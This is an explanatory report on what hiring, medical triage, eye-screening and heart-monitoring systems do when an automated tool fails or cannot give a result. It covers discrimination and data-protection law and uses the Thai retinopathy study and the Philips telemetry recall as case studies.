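| Reject | 90 (18%) | 60 (12%) | 0.67 |
| Pass everyone | 290 (58%) | 360 (72%) | 0.81 |
| Keyword filter that passes 30% of men and 20% of women | 150 (30%) | 120 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Recruiters who pass 30% of each, or a hold until the tool returns | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 1.00 |

Since 1978, US agencies have compared these rates using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, they generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Rejecting everyone in the second week gives a ratio of 0.67, well below the threshold. Under US federal law, the employer could then have to show that the practice was job-related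 and necessary for the business, which would be difficult because a server outage has nothing to do with an applicant's suitability.

Passing everyone while the tool is down reverses the advantage and keeps the ratio only just above the threshold. If the tool had assessed 310 men and 190 women in the first week, the ratio would have fallen below it, to 0.77. An employer cannot assume that a lenient default is legally safe, because leniency towards late applicants puts early ones at a disadvantage.

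The keyword filter is the easiest case to miss. It passes women at two-thirds of the rate for men, but the combined ratio for the two weeks is exactly 0.80 because the tool's even results in the first week dilute the filter's uneven ones. The same would happen with recruiters who were equally harsh on women. An employer should therefore calculate pass rates for the outage separately, as well as for the whole round.

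An ordinary bias test of the tool would not reveal any of this, because it examines the grades that the tool gave, and the people at risk in an outage are those who never receive one. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, for example, describes a test on people who applied to Workday itself for jobs in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026, covering the five types of job with the most applications. Such a test can show whether the tool grades men and women alike.

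### When a rejection caused by an outage is an automated decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. As TLT, a law firm, summarizes the article, it prohibits such decisions with three exceptions:

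- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- the person has given explicit consent
- EU or national law allows it

The rejection was automated even though the screening tool was down. A program opened the applicant's record, found no score and sent a rejection email, and nobody considered the application. Article 22 covers automated decisions with or without profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so it can apply to a rejection made without any evaluation. The decision is still automated if a manager wrote the rule "no score, no interview", because people write the rules for other automated decisions too.

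The position is less clear if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on a German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

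The SCHUFA ruling is about a score, so applying it to a missing score is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. If a company's recruiters turn down nearly everyone whose grade is blank, the blank determines the outcome, as a poor score did at the bank. The blank has very little effect if recruiters read the ungraded CVs and invite about as many of those candidates as usual. An employer can find out which is the case by counting how many ungraded candidates its recruiters invited in the past.

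Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. This matters in an outage because the 500 applicants do not know they have anything to object to.

Of the three exceptions, employers with very many applicants would probably rely on the one for contracts, arguing that they cannot hire anyone without automated screening. That argument is weak for an outage, because the company could have held the applications for two days or asked its recruiters to read them instead of rejecting anyone automatically. Even when the exception applies, applicants can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an honest answer here would be that the software rejected them because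 it had no score for them.

Replacing the model with a keyword filter would not solve the problem, because Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind and the rejection would still be automated.

### The change in UK law

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. According to Maxwell's *You're Hired*, the new provisions come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" in its March 2026 consultation, as quoted by Inside Privacy.

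A British employer may therefore be able to reject the 500 applicants automatically, provided it uses no sensitive data such as health records, which remain subject to stricter conditions. It must then tell the applicants about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the tool fails silently, the employer cannot provide these safeguards because it does not know that its software has been making these decisions, so a rejection default that would be lawful with careful planning can become unlawful.

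In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO accepts that automation can help employers handle large numbers of applications quickly and consistently, but calls on businesses to check their safeguards. Its report on recruitment, summarized by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), found that most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

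### A recruiter's signature on 500 rejections

Suppose the software only puts the 500 names on a list with the note "no score", and a recruiter clicks a button to reject them all. A person has now approved every decision, but this is unlikely to satisfy the ICO. Under its test, a person must have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Their involvement must also be active, not a "rubber stamp".

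The recruiter in the example may well have the authority to save any of the 500 applicants from rejection. But if she spends ten minutes on the list, she has 1.2 seconds for each person, which is too little time to decide whether to use it. Reading a sample would not help much. If she reads 50 CVs, finds nobody suitable and rejects the other 450 applicants on that basis, nobody has considered those 450.

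Review during an outage also differs from ordinary review, in which a recruiter can check whether the tool's score and reasons fit the CV. Without a score, the recruiter has to read the application itself. This takes longer, which explains why the button is attractive. ICO (2026), an assessment of the ICO's draft guidance, refers to evidence of inconsistent human involvement.

Signing off on a whole batch of applications is less troubling if the recruiter is holding them or advancing them to the next round, since nobody loses an opportunity without individual consideration. The employer could set up its software to let recruiters hold or advance applicants in bulk but require them to open each CV before rejecting an applicant.

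The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a comparable standard. Under the bill, "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for a job applicant would surely include the CV. The recruiter with the button would fail on this requirement alone. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's output and its limits, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output".

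### What American employers have to watch

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. An outage there mainly raises questions of discrimination, and a growing number of state and city rules add duties about notices, records and review.

Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, to stop using disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The theory, which underlies the four-fifths guideline, lets people challenge a practice that harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. The order binds federal agencies, but applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

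The most prominent of these private cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. According to HR Dive (2026), the first plaintiff alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, and in March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday denies the allegations, and the court has not yet decided whether the company's tools discriminated against anyone.

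The current dispute over who belongs in the group shows why an employer should record which applications its tool assessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. To belong, each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that this happened. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing on the motion is due on 9 March 2027.

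Workday uses that comparison to argue that its software did not cause the rejections. The comparison also shows how little an applicant can learn from a rejection. Someone who applied during an outage might not count as "scored", but if the software rejected them by default for lacking a score, it could well count as having "screened" them. Neither side could settle this without a log of whether the tool gave an answer for each applicant and, if it didn't, what the software did.

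Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and candidates who live in the city have been notified in advance. The law covers tools built on methods such as machine learning, so it probably doesn't cover a manually written keyword list. During an outage, an employer could therefore switch from an audited tool to a cruder one that needs no audit. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day per violation and mentions a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller that criticized the city's enforcement.

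As a side effect, the law helps some employers prepare for outages. Dayforce shows an "R" for "Restricted" instead of a grade for applicants who live in New York City, so employers who use the product and hire there already have to assess some applicants without its grades. If they do this well, they have a human review default in daily use, as Amazon's engineers recommend for any substitute. Otherwise, they can see the problem before an outage extends it to all applicants.

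California has two relevant sets of rules. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations also cover programs that only assist a human decision, so they probably apply to a keyword filter. The state's privacy rules are narrower. According to PYMNTS, they cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which seems to include a default that rejects people without anyone reading their applications.

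Colorado's law is the newest and has changed the most. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Employers must tell applicants beforehand that they use a covered tool. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the employer must explain its role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and provide meaningful human review, although the employer has to provide the review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable".

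The act is less clear about a tool that is down, but it seems to cover a program that marks applicants as "reject" because their score is missing. The act defines the technology very broadly, as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information for a decision. It applies only if the technology's output is a real factor in the decision and affects the result. An employer could argue that a tool without an output cannot have influenced anything, but the program that rejects applicants has its own output, which completely decides the case. The same reasoning would apply to a keyword filter. The act exempts some simple tools, such as spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so a recruiter who lists applicants in an ordinary spreadsheet is unlikely to be covered.

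Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed AI rules on 19 November 2026. An employer that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable will have to support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the cost of review, the availability of qualified staff and the possible harm to the applicant. An employer that rejected 500 people in an outage could receive many requests at once, and would be in a poor position to cite a shortage of reviewers that its own default had caused. An interim draft from October is also relevant to unreadable CVs, because it would require a rejection notice to specify any missing information about the applicant, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

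It is uncertain when the state will be able to enforce the act. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Applicants cannot sue under the act, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

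Blaming its software, whether for a faulty score or an outage, will not help an employer much in that kind of lawsuit. Colorado's act provides that using an automated tool is no defence to liability under other laws, and Mills reports that Connecticut has had a similar rule for discrimination claims since October 2026.

### How well recruiters choose without the tool

The adverse-impact example assumed that recruiters pass 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women, as the tool does. Real recruiters may be stricter or more lenient than the tool, disagree with each other, or have their own biases, so sending them the applications does not guarantee equal treatment.

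In two experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by screening CVs. For an employer that normally uses AI interviews, falling back on CVs during an outage could therefore mean a clearly weaker group of finalists. The fallback would probably matter less for the company in the example, because its tool reads CVs too. The experiments suggest that CVs are a limited basis for choosing people, but they do not show whether a recruiter or a CV tool makes better use of them. They also measure success at the final interview, which is an imperfect guide to job performance.

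Gender bias is the subject of *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters who can consult a list of candidates recommended by AI or ignore it. The study separates four things that an employer could easily confuse:

- the gender balance of the AI's recommendations before anyone looks at them
- the recruiters' judgements of the recommended candidates
- the candidates whom recruiters add by hand after seeing the recommendations
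- the candidates whom recruiters find when they skip the recommendations altogether

The last of these is closest to an outage, but the recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the AI, often based on the industry or how hard they expected the job to be to fill. A difference in gender balance between jobs where they used the AI and jobs where they didn't could therefore come from the jobs themselves. In an outage, recruiters would also have to work without AI on the jobs for which they normally use it, and their results on other jobs may be a poor guide to how they would do.

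An employer can use an outage to check how consistent its recruiters are. Two of them could independently read the same 100 of the 500 unassessed CVs, and the company could count how often they agree. Once the tool is running again, it could score the same CVs, and the company could compare the pass rates for men and women under each method. Disagreement with the tool would not prove the recruiters wrong, since the tool's scores are not necessarily right. But if the two recruiters disagree on a third of the applicants, the company will know that its human review default depends heavily on who reads the CV, and it could have a second person read every application that the first would reject. At five minutes per CV and a 30 percent pass rate, that adds about 29 hours to the original 42.

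## Medical triage and eye screening: telling staff that no assessment was made

If an eye clinic mistakes a missing result for a normal one, the patient may lose some of their sight. Designers of medical AI therefore have to show staff when no assessment was made and tell them what to do next. KinyaMed, a prototype for health centres in Rwanda, returns an error when it has no label. A Google eye-screening tool, which nurses in Thailand tried out in 2018 and 2019, did not grade poor photographs, and the first default for those patients proved expensive.

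### A triage prototype that refuses to guess

KinyaMed is meant to help nurses decide whom to see first. A patient or relative describes the problem in written Kinyarwanda, and a model labels the message critical, urgent or routine. Nobody has used it with patients. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, reports that no clinician has checked the labels and that no model has passed the project's own acceptance test. The system therefore normally runs without a usable model, and the failsafe default is one of its more developed parts.

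The clinic's software sends each message to an endpoint, a server address that accepts messages and returns answers. If no model is loaded, or the model cannot classify the message or takes too long to answer, the endpoint returns an error with instructions for staff to triage the patient manually. It also writes nothing to the database (no symptom report, urgency label or place in the queue), so a nurse cannot later mistake a half-finished record for an assessment.

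Slow answers might be common. Bayizere measured only one machine, a laptop, which would need roughly 26 times its available throughput to meet the specified response time with the planned number of simultaneous users.

In an earlier version, when no model was configured, a program assigned a label based on keywords in the message. In a test on Kinyarwanda messages, it caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confidently worded message. This was close to the pass default in the clinic example, but worse in one respect, because staff saw a label and had no reason to look again. Bayizere removed the program on the grounds that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".

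The exact error rates behind this decision are lost because Bayizere never saved the script that produced them to the project's records. The paper therefore gives only their direction and marks the figures as not reproducible. Precise rates might not have proved much anyway, since the project's test data consist of thousands of variations on a few sentences. The set used for most measurements has 17,942 messages built from nine sentences, four of them critical. The decision still seems right, because a substitute for triage needs good evidence that it catches most critical cases, and this one had none.

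The design still uses keywords, but more safely, because they can only raise a message's urgency. Before the model runs, a separate set of rules can mark a message as critical if it contains a listed term, and the database blocks these rules from lowering urgency. A patient who uses none of the listed words is no worse off than they would be without the list. The list is empty for now because no clinician has approved any terms.

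Writing nothing has a cost too. When the model comes back, it has no stored messages to work through, and patients may have to describe their symptoms again. An alternative would be to save the message with the label "not assessed" and put it high in the queue. KinyaMed already does something like this when the model declines to answer or has low confidence. Those cases rank below critical ones but above urgent and routine ones, since the system knows nothing about how ill the patients are. (The paper does not make entirely clear which unclassifiable messages join the queue and which produce an error.)

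This ranking works only while unassessed cases are rare. In the model Bayizere examined, confidence in a "critical" label never exceeded 55 percent, which was low enough to send a case to a clinician. Every case would have gone to a clinician, so the queue would no longer have sorted patients.

### A model that answers without reading

Bayizere also came across the opposite problem, a model that could not read its input and answered anyway.

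A language model needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The tokenizer's files are stored with the model's, and someone who copies or renames the folder can leave them behind. When this happened in the project, the loading software raised no error and created a vocabulary of only five entries, so every word in a message became "unknown". The model then gave the answer it would give with no information about the patient. Its probabilities looked normal, it gave the same answer to the same input every time, and the labels were in the right order.

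In a clinic, this would look like a working service. Someone with chest pain and someone who wants a repeat prescription could get the same label. Bayizere first thought training had gone wrong, and found the real cause only because the results contradicted an earlier measurement.

The remedy is simple. The project's testing tool now checks how many words the tokenizer knows and what share of a text it fails to recognise, and Bayizere recommends running the same check whenever a service starts. A clinic could add two test messages, one clearly critical and one clearly routine, and switch to its default if the model mislabels either one. One message would not be enough, because a broken model that labels everything critical would pass a test that used only a critical message.

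Bayizere also proposes, but has not built, a check for unstable answers. The server would run the model twice, once on the original message and once on a copy without capitals or punctuation, and refuse to answer if the labels differed. This would catch some unreliable labels but not the missing tokenizer, because both copies would get the same meaningless answer.

The error message can also fail to arrive. KinyaMed's model runs on a server, and the health centres it is meant for have unreliable internet connections. If the connection drops, the queue screen keeps showing the last list it received, without saying how old it is. Patients who arrive afterwards are missing from the list, and messages sent during the outage are lost. The computer in the clinic therefore has to produce the warning about a lost connection itself. As a first step, the screen could show a line such as "Last updated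 14:05" that turns red after a few minutes.

### Eye photographs that Google's tool would not grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand wanted to screen 60 percent of people with diabetes every year. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

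Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and specialists typically replied one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually had an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to recognise a diseased eye but did not know how to judge the severity.

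Google's tool could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes. To learn how it would fit into a working clinic, researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing nurses. The project ran from November 2018 to August 2019 in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to MediaPost's *Google Failed Healthcare Project Sends Developers Back To Drawing Board* (2020). A separate study measured the tool's accuracy during the same period.

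To avoid guessing, the tool rejected images below a set quality, which made up more than a fifth of the total. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blurs and dark areas that could hide the parts of the eye the tool had to assess.

The first default was referral. If the tool could not grade an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take more time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the eye looked healthy and the trip was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs, hoping the tool would accept them.

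Slow internet connections made the wait longer. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been there since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

The researchers then changed the default so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patients' medical records, and referred only those who needed an examination. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety about possible false alarms. Both defaults rely on a specialist, but under the second one the specialist sees the photograph first, so the patient may not have to travel.

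It also takes up specialists' time, which the tool was meant to save. Screening 60 percent of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million a year. If a fifth of them had a rejected image, specialists would have to look at 540,000 cases, or 2,700 each, about 11 per working day. That is a lot on top of their other patients, though reading everyone's images would mean 13,500 each.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that specialists in the accuracy study read every image as a safety measure, including those the tool had graded. A missing grade could do much less harm there, because a person would look at the photograph anyway. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5 percent) got a referral. This figure combines people with signs of disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many referrals were due to the default.

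### What "insufficient quality" means for a patient

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised an eye-screening system called IDx-DR. The system can detect more than mild retinopathy, not detect it, or report "insufficient quality". Under the instructions in the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), staff who get an "insufficient quality" result should always retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. If the system still gives no result after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have a sight-threatening disease or another problem such as a cataract.

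In the company's trial, 38 participants ended up with "insufficient quality", and an independent reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 10 of them, or 26 percent. (The number without a result is given as 33 elsewhere in the summary.) Among the 581 people whom the system cleared, 25 had the disease, or about 4 percent. People without a result were about six times as likely to have the disease as those with a negative one. With only 38 people, the true share could be from about 13 to 43 percent, but even 13 percent is three times the rate among those cleared. The trial deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes, so both shares would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

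The operators in the trial had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. They succeeded at the first attempt with 65 percent of participants. One or two retries added only another 12 percentage points, but a third added almost 20. Eye drops probably explain the larger gain, because the operators succeeded within two retries with 76.4 percent of participants, exactly the share who did not need drops. Repeated retries without drops therefore mostly waste the patient's time.

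A competing product, EyeArt, shows a similar pattern. Its maker re-ran an earlier trial's photographs through a new version of the software, and FDA (2023) gives results for 1,281 eyes. Without drops, the software graded 88.4 percent of eyes. After operators used drops where necessary, it graded 99.1 percent, and the number of eyes without a result fell from 149 to 12.

| Tool | What was counted | Share without a result | At what stage |
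|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tool in Thailand | Images | More than 20% | Everyday work in the clinics |
| IDx-DR | Participants | About 4% | After up to five retries, with drops if needed |
| EyeArt | Eyes | 11.6% | First photographs, without drops |
| EyeArt | Eyes | 0.9% | After drops where needed |

These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because one patient can have several rejected images and a trial with trained operators is an easier setting than a crowded clinic. They are also several years old. The third output remains in a later version of IDx-DR and is also in another device, AEYE-DS, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* and Innolitics (2022).

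A tool's measured accuracy also depends on how its refusals are counted. EyeArt's maker calculated the share of diseased eyes that the software finds twice, counting every ungradable eye first as a wrong answer and then as a right one. The result rose only from 94.7 to 95.2 percent. The gap would be wider at the refusal rate seen in Thailand. A tool that correctly assesses 90 percent of the images it grades but refuses 20 percent of all images would score 72 percent if refusals counted as wrong and 92 percent if they counted as right.

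### What to put in the warning

In *Triage functionality in EU regions*, a post on its community forum, Microsoft told customers that it had temporarily disabled medical triage for services running in the EU. It said that triage still worked in the US and that the built-in medical knowledge base worked everywhere. This is useful to a software administrator, but a nurse would be unlikely to find the post. Microsoft also gave no reason, did not suggest what to do with patients in the meantime, and promised only an update once triage was back.

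Staff need to know that nobody has assessed the patient, why, what to do now, who is responsible and when to try again. The table gives possible wording for when a tool cannot grade an eye scan and when a hospital triage tool is down.

| Information | Ungradable eye scan | Triage tool that is down |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | "No result for the left eye. It may or may not be healthy." | "NOT ASSESSED. The tool has not checked how urgent this patient is." |
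| Reason | "The photograph is too dark." | "The triage tool has been down since 02:10." |
| What to do now | "Darken the room and take it again." | "Triage this patient by hand with the paper form." |
| Who is responsible | "If there is still no result, the eye specialist on duty will read the photographs by Friday." | "The nurse in charge decides who is seen first." |
| When to retry | "Retry once now and once after eye drops. Then stop." | "Wait until this notice disappears, then enter the patient again. Nothing has been saved." |

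The first line of the message has to prevent staff from taking a missing result for good news and patients from taking it for bad news, particularly if the next thing patients hear is that they must see a specialist. "Insufficient quality" is accurate, but a nurse in a hurry could take it as a remark about the photograph and forget that the patient still has no result.

Staff need to know why no assessment was made, because the reason determines what they should do next. Retaking the photograph helps if the first one was too dark, but not if the server is down. IDx-DR and EyeArt both give operators feedback on image quality, and EyeArt does so as they take the pictures. If a system reports only "ungradable", nurses have to guess how to fix the problem, and in Thailand some guessed that editing the image would help.

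The instruction staff receive when no assessment was made has to be one they can follow immediately. "Refer to a specialist" is easy to follow in a city hospital but hard in a clinic whose patients would need a day off work to see one. The designers could let each clinic write its own instruction, as long as they do not allow it to be left blank.

Naming a responsible person helps prevent missed follow-up. Otherwise, after a refusal, the nurse may assume that the specialist will follow up, while the specialist has never heard of the patient. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the European instructions for IDx-DR, requires staff to refer every patient who still has no result after troubleshooting, but somebody has to check that the patient went. A deadline makes this easier because a specialist's list can then show which readings are overdue.

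To write the last line of the warning, designers have to know what their software does with a case after an error. KinyaMed writes nothing after an error, so staff who wait for a later assessment will not get one. If a system keeps cases and assesses them later, the warning should include this, along with a reminder not to delay care until then.

The message also has to be in a language the reader understands. KinyaMed is designed for Kinyarwanda, English, French and Swahili, but its patient messages exist only in Kinyarwanda and Swahili, where a speaker of each language has written them. In English and French, the system shows that the text is pending. This is better than an unchecked machine translation of a medical instruction, but an English-speaking patient still needs someone to explain what to do. Hospitals can write and translate their warnings before an outage, since most of the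 text will be the same each time.

### Will staff ignore it?

The main objection to warnings is that they add work and people stop reading them. The Thai study gives this some support. Nurses who disagreed with a refusal did not simply accept it, and if a tool refuses one image in five, nurses will see the same message many times a day.

If the tool leaves a blank space instead of stating that no assessment was made, staff may read it as "no risk found". The IDx-DR trial allows a rough estimate of how many more patients would be missed as a result. Of 1,000 patients with the trial's rates of disease and missing results, about 40 would have no result, and about 10 of those would have more than mild retinopathy. The system would wrongly clear about 29 others. If staff treated the blanks as negative, the number of missed patients would therefore rise from 29 to 39. If the tool gave no result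 for 200 patients instead of 40, as might happen in a badly lit clinic, and the other rates stayed the same, treating the blanks as negative would raise the number of missed patients from 24 to 77.

One warning in four would therefore concern someone who is ill, which is a good reason to read each one. In a clinic where the disease is rarer, that share would be smaller and the objection stronger.

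None of these studies compared a warning with a blank screen, so they cannot show how many staff would overlook either one. People can miss events when an aid gives no alert, as a heart-monitoring service later found. Training also cannot help staff tell what a blank screen means, because the screen looks the same whether the tool found nothing, is still working or never received the image.

The most effective way to keep warnings readable is to need fewer of them, through better lighting, feedback while the nurse is taking the photograph, and eye drops after the second failure. During an outage, staff would learn to click away fifty identical pop-ups. One notice at the top of the screen can instead give the reason and the instructions, and each patient's entry then needs only the words "not assessed".

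The software can also keep a case open until someone records what they did, for example "retaken", "sent to specialist" or "triaged by hand". This adds a few seconds per patient, but it gives the clinic a list of patients nobody has dealt with to check at the end of each shift.

Sometimes staff resist a warning because the action it requires is unreasonable. The Thai nurses understood the refusals but objected to sending patients to another clinic because a photograph was too dark, and new wording would not have changed their minds. Having a specialist look at the photograph first removed much of their reason to work around the tool. If staff ignore a warning, a clinic should therefore ask them what they think of the instruction before making the text larger.

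## A heart-monitoring service that stopped sending recordings to reviewers

The specialists in Thailand could help patients only because the rejected eye photographs reached them for review. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software in a heart-monitoring service that Philips runs in the United States failed to send some heart recordings to the technicians who were supposed to check them. The technicians kept working and reports kept going out, so the failure was hard to notice.

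Doctors prescribe the service, called mobile cardiac outpatient telemetry, to people who may have occasional abnormal heart rhythms, for example after unexplained fainting or a stroke. Patients wear a sensor at home for up to 30 days. The service is not for people with potentially life-threatening rhythms who need monitoring in hospital. Braemar (2024), the user manual from the Philips subsidiary that makes the equipment, also warns that the service is not an emergency service.

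### From the patch to the prescriber

The normal path has five stages, according to the FDA application reproduced in Innolitics' *Braemar Telemetry Patch System* and the brochure Philips' *MCOT (Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry)* (2022):

1. A patch with four electrodes records the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) and sends it by Bluetooth to a monitor, which is a locked-down mobile phone.
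2. An algorithm on the monitor looks for abnormal rhythms, and the monitor sends the data to a monitoring centre over the mobile network.
3. At the centre, the Monitoring Service Application processes the incoming events and routes them to staff.
4. A cardiology technician looks at the recording and decides whether the algorithm was right.
5. The prescriber receives regular reports, and a prompt notification if an event meets criteria that the prescriber can adjust.

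The fault was in the third stage. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the application was running with a step called "Secondary Analysis" disabled, so "a percentage of ECG events" never reached a technician. The FDA does not give the percentage or explain what the step did. All customers used a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect any of them.

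Some of the lost events were serious enough that the prescriber should have heard about them. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists these rhythms:

- atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke
- pauses, in which the heart briefly stops beating
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers
- ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in the lower chambers that can be fatal
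- second- or third-degree AV block, in which some or all of the signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones

The FDA describes episodes among the unsent recordings as "algorithm-identified", so the automated part of the service had worked. The failure was in the human check that followed.

It's debatable whether the algorithm is AI. The brochure calls it SmartDetectAI, and in May 2024, before the fault ended, Philips (2024) promoted "the AI-powered data platform behind MCOT". Philips' *Get insights powered by our SmartDetect algorithm* calls it only a proprietary algorithm, and the FDA's recall documents mention only an algorithm. The patch system that the FDA cleared in 2016 used the same algorithm as a device cleared in April 2010, so it is unlikely to be a modern neural network, although Philips may have changed it since. It is also unknown whether the disabled step used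 AI.

### The recall

The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, and knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report does not necessarily show that a device caused or contributed to an injury. For example, a patient with an unreviewed ventricular tachycardia might have died even if a technician had phoned the doctor at once. The number of people harmed could also be higher than reported, because a doctor who received an incomplete report in 2023 had no reason to connect a patient's later stroke with the software.

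A missed notification can leave a patient without care that they would otherwise have received. In a trial that Philips presented in May 2024, the most urgent notifications led to unscheduled follow-up care for more than 85 percent of patients and to a procedure for more than 25 percent. The events lost in the fault may have been less urgent on average, so these percentages can't be applied to them directly.

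The FDA gives the cause as "use error", which suggests that someone set up or operated the software wrongly. The agency can still revise this while the recall is open. In a statement quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall after Philips heart monitor software failed to send alerts*, Philips called the cause "a software configuration issue" and said it had found the problem by monitoring the product after sale. The company has not said publicly who disabled the step, or why.

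Philips sent its customers a letter on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended and about 29 months after a patient might have worn the patch in July 2022. The recall's start date is less certain because the FDA's database at first gave 20 November, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025.

No one had to return a device. Philips had kept the recordings and offered to process them again, which would have been impossible if the software had discarded whatever it failed to route. Prescribers had to log in to a website and choose all, some or none of their listed patients for reprocessing. They would then receive a report of any changes. The report would include any urgent events found in the new analysis, but Philips would not phone the practice about them, as it normally might. It also left doctors to contact their patients.

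This correction also has a default. A practice that overlooks the letter, or has closed since 2022, will presumably choose no patients, and its patients may never learn that their reports were incomplete. Philips could instead have reprocessed every affected recording without relying on busy doctors to request it, and phoned the practices with the worst results, though this would have taken technicians many hours.

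### How human review can fail silently

Human review depends on a system that delivers cases to the reviewer. When delivery fails, the technician's queue is only slightly shorter, as it would be on a quiet day, and the prescriber gets a report with fewer abnormal rhythms, which makes the patient look healthier. Nobody had chosen for the service to fail open, but it had in effect done so, because an event that no technician saw had the same result for the patient as one that a technician had judged harmless.

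According to the brochure, certified technicians review every report. This may have been true for the whole two years, because a technician can check a report carefully without knowing which events are missing from it.

The monitor tests itself and warns the patient if an electrode comes loose or the battery runs low. The manual also tells patients to stay within mobile coverage, because events may otherwise not reach the monitoring centre. But these safeguards cover only the first two stages. During the fault, a patient with a full battery and a good signal would have had good reason to think the service was working.

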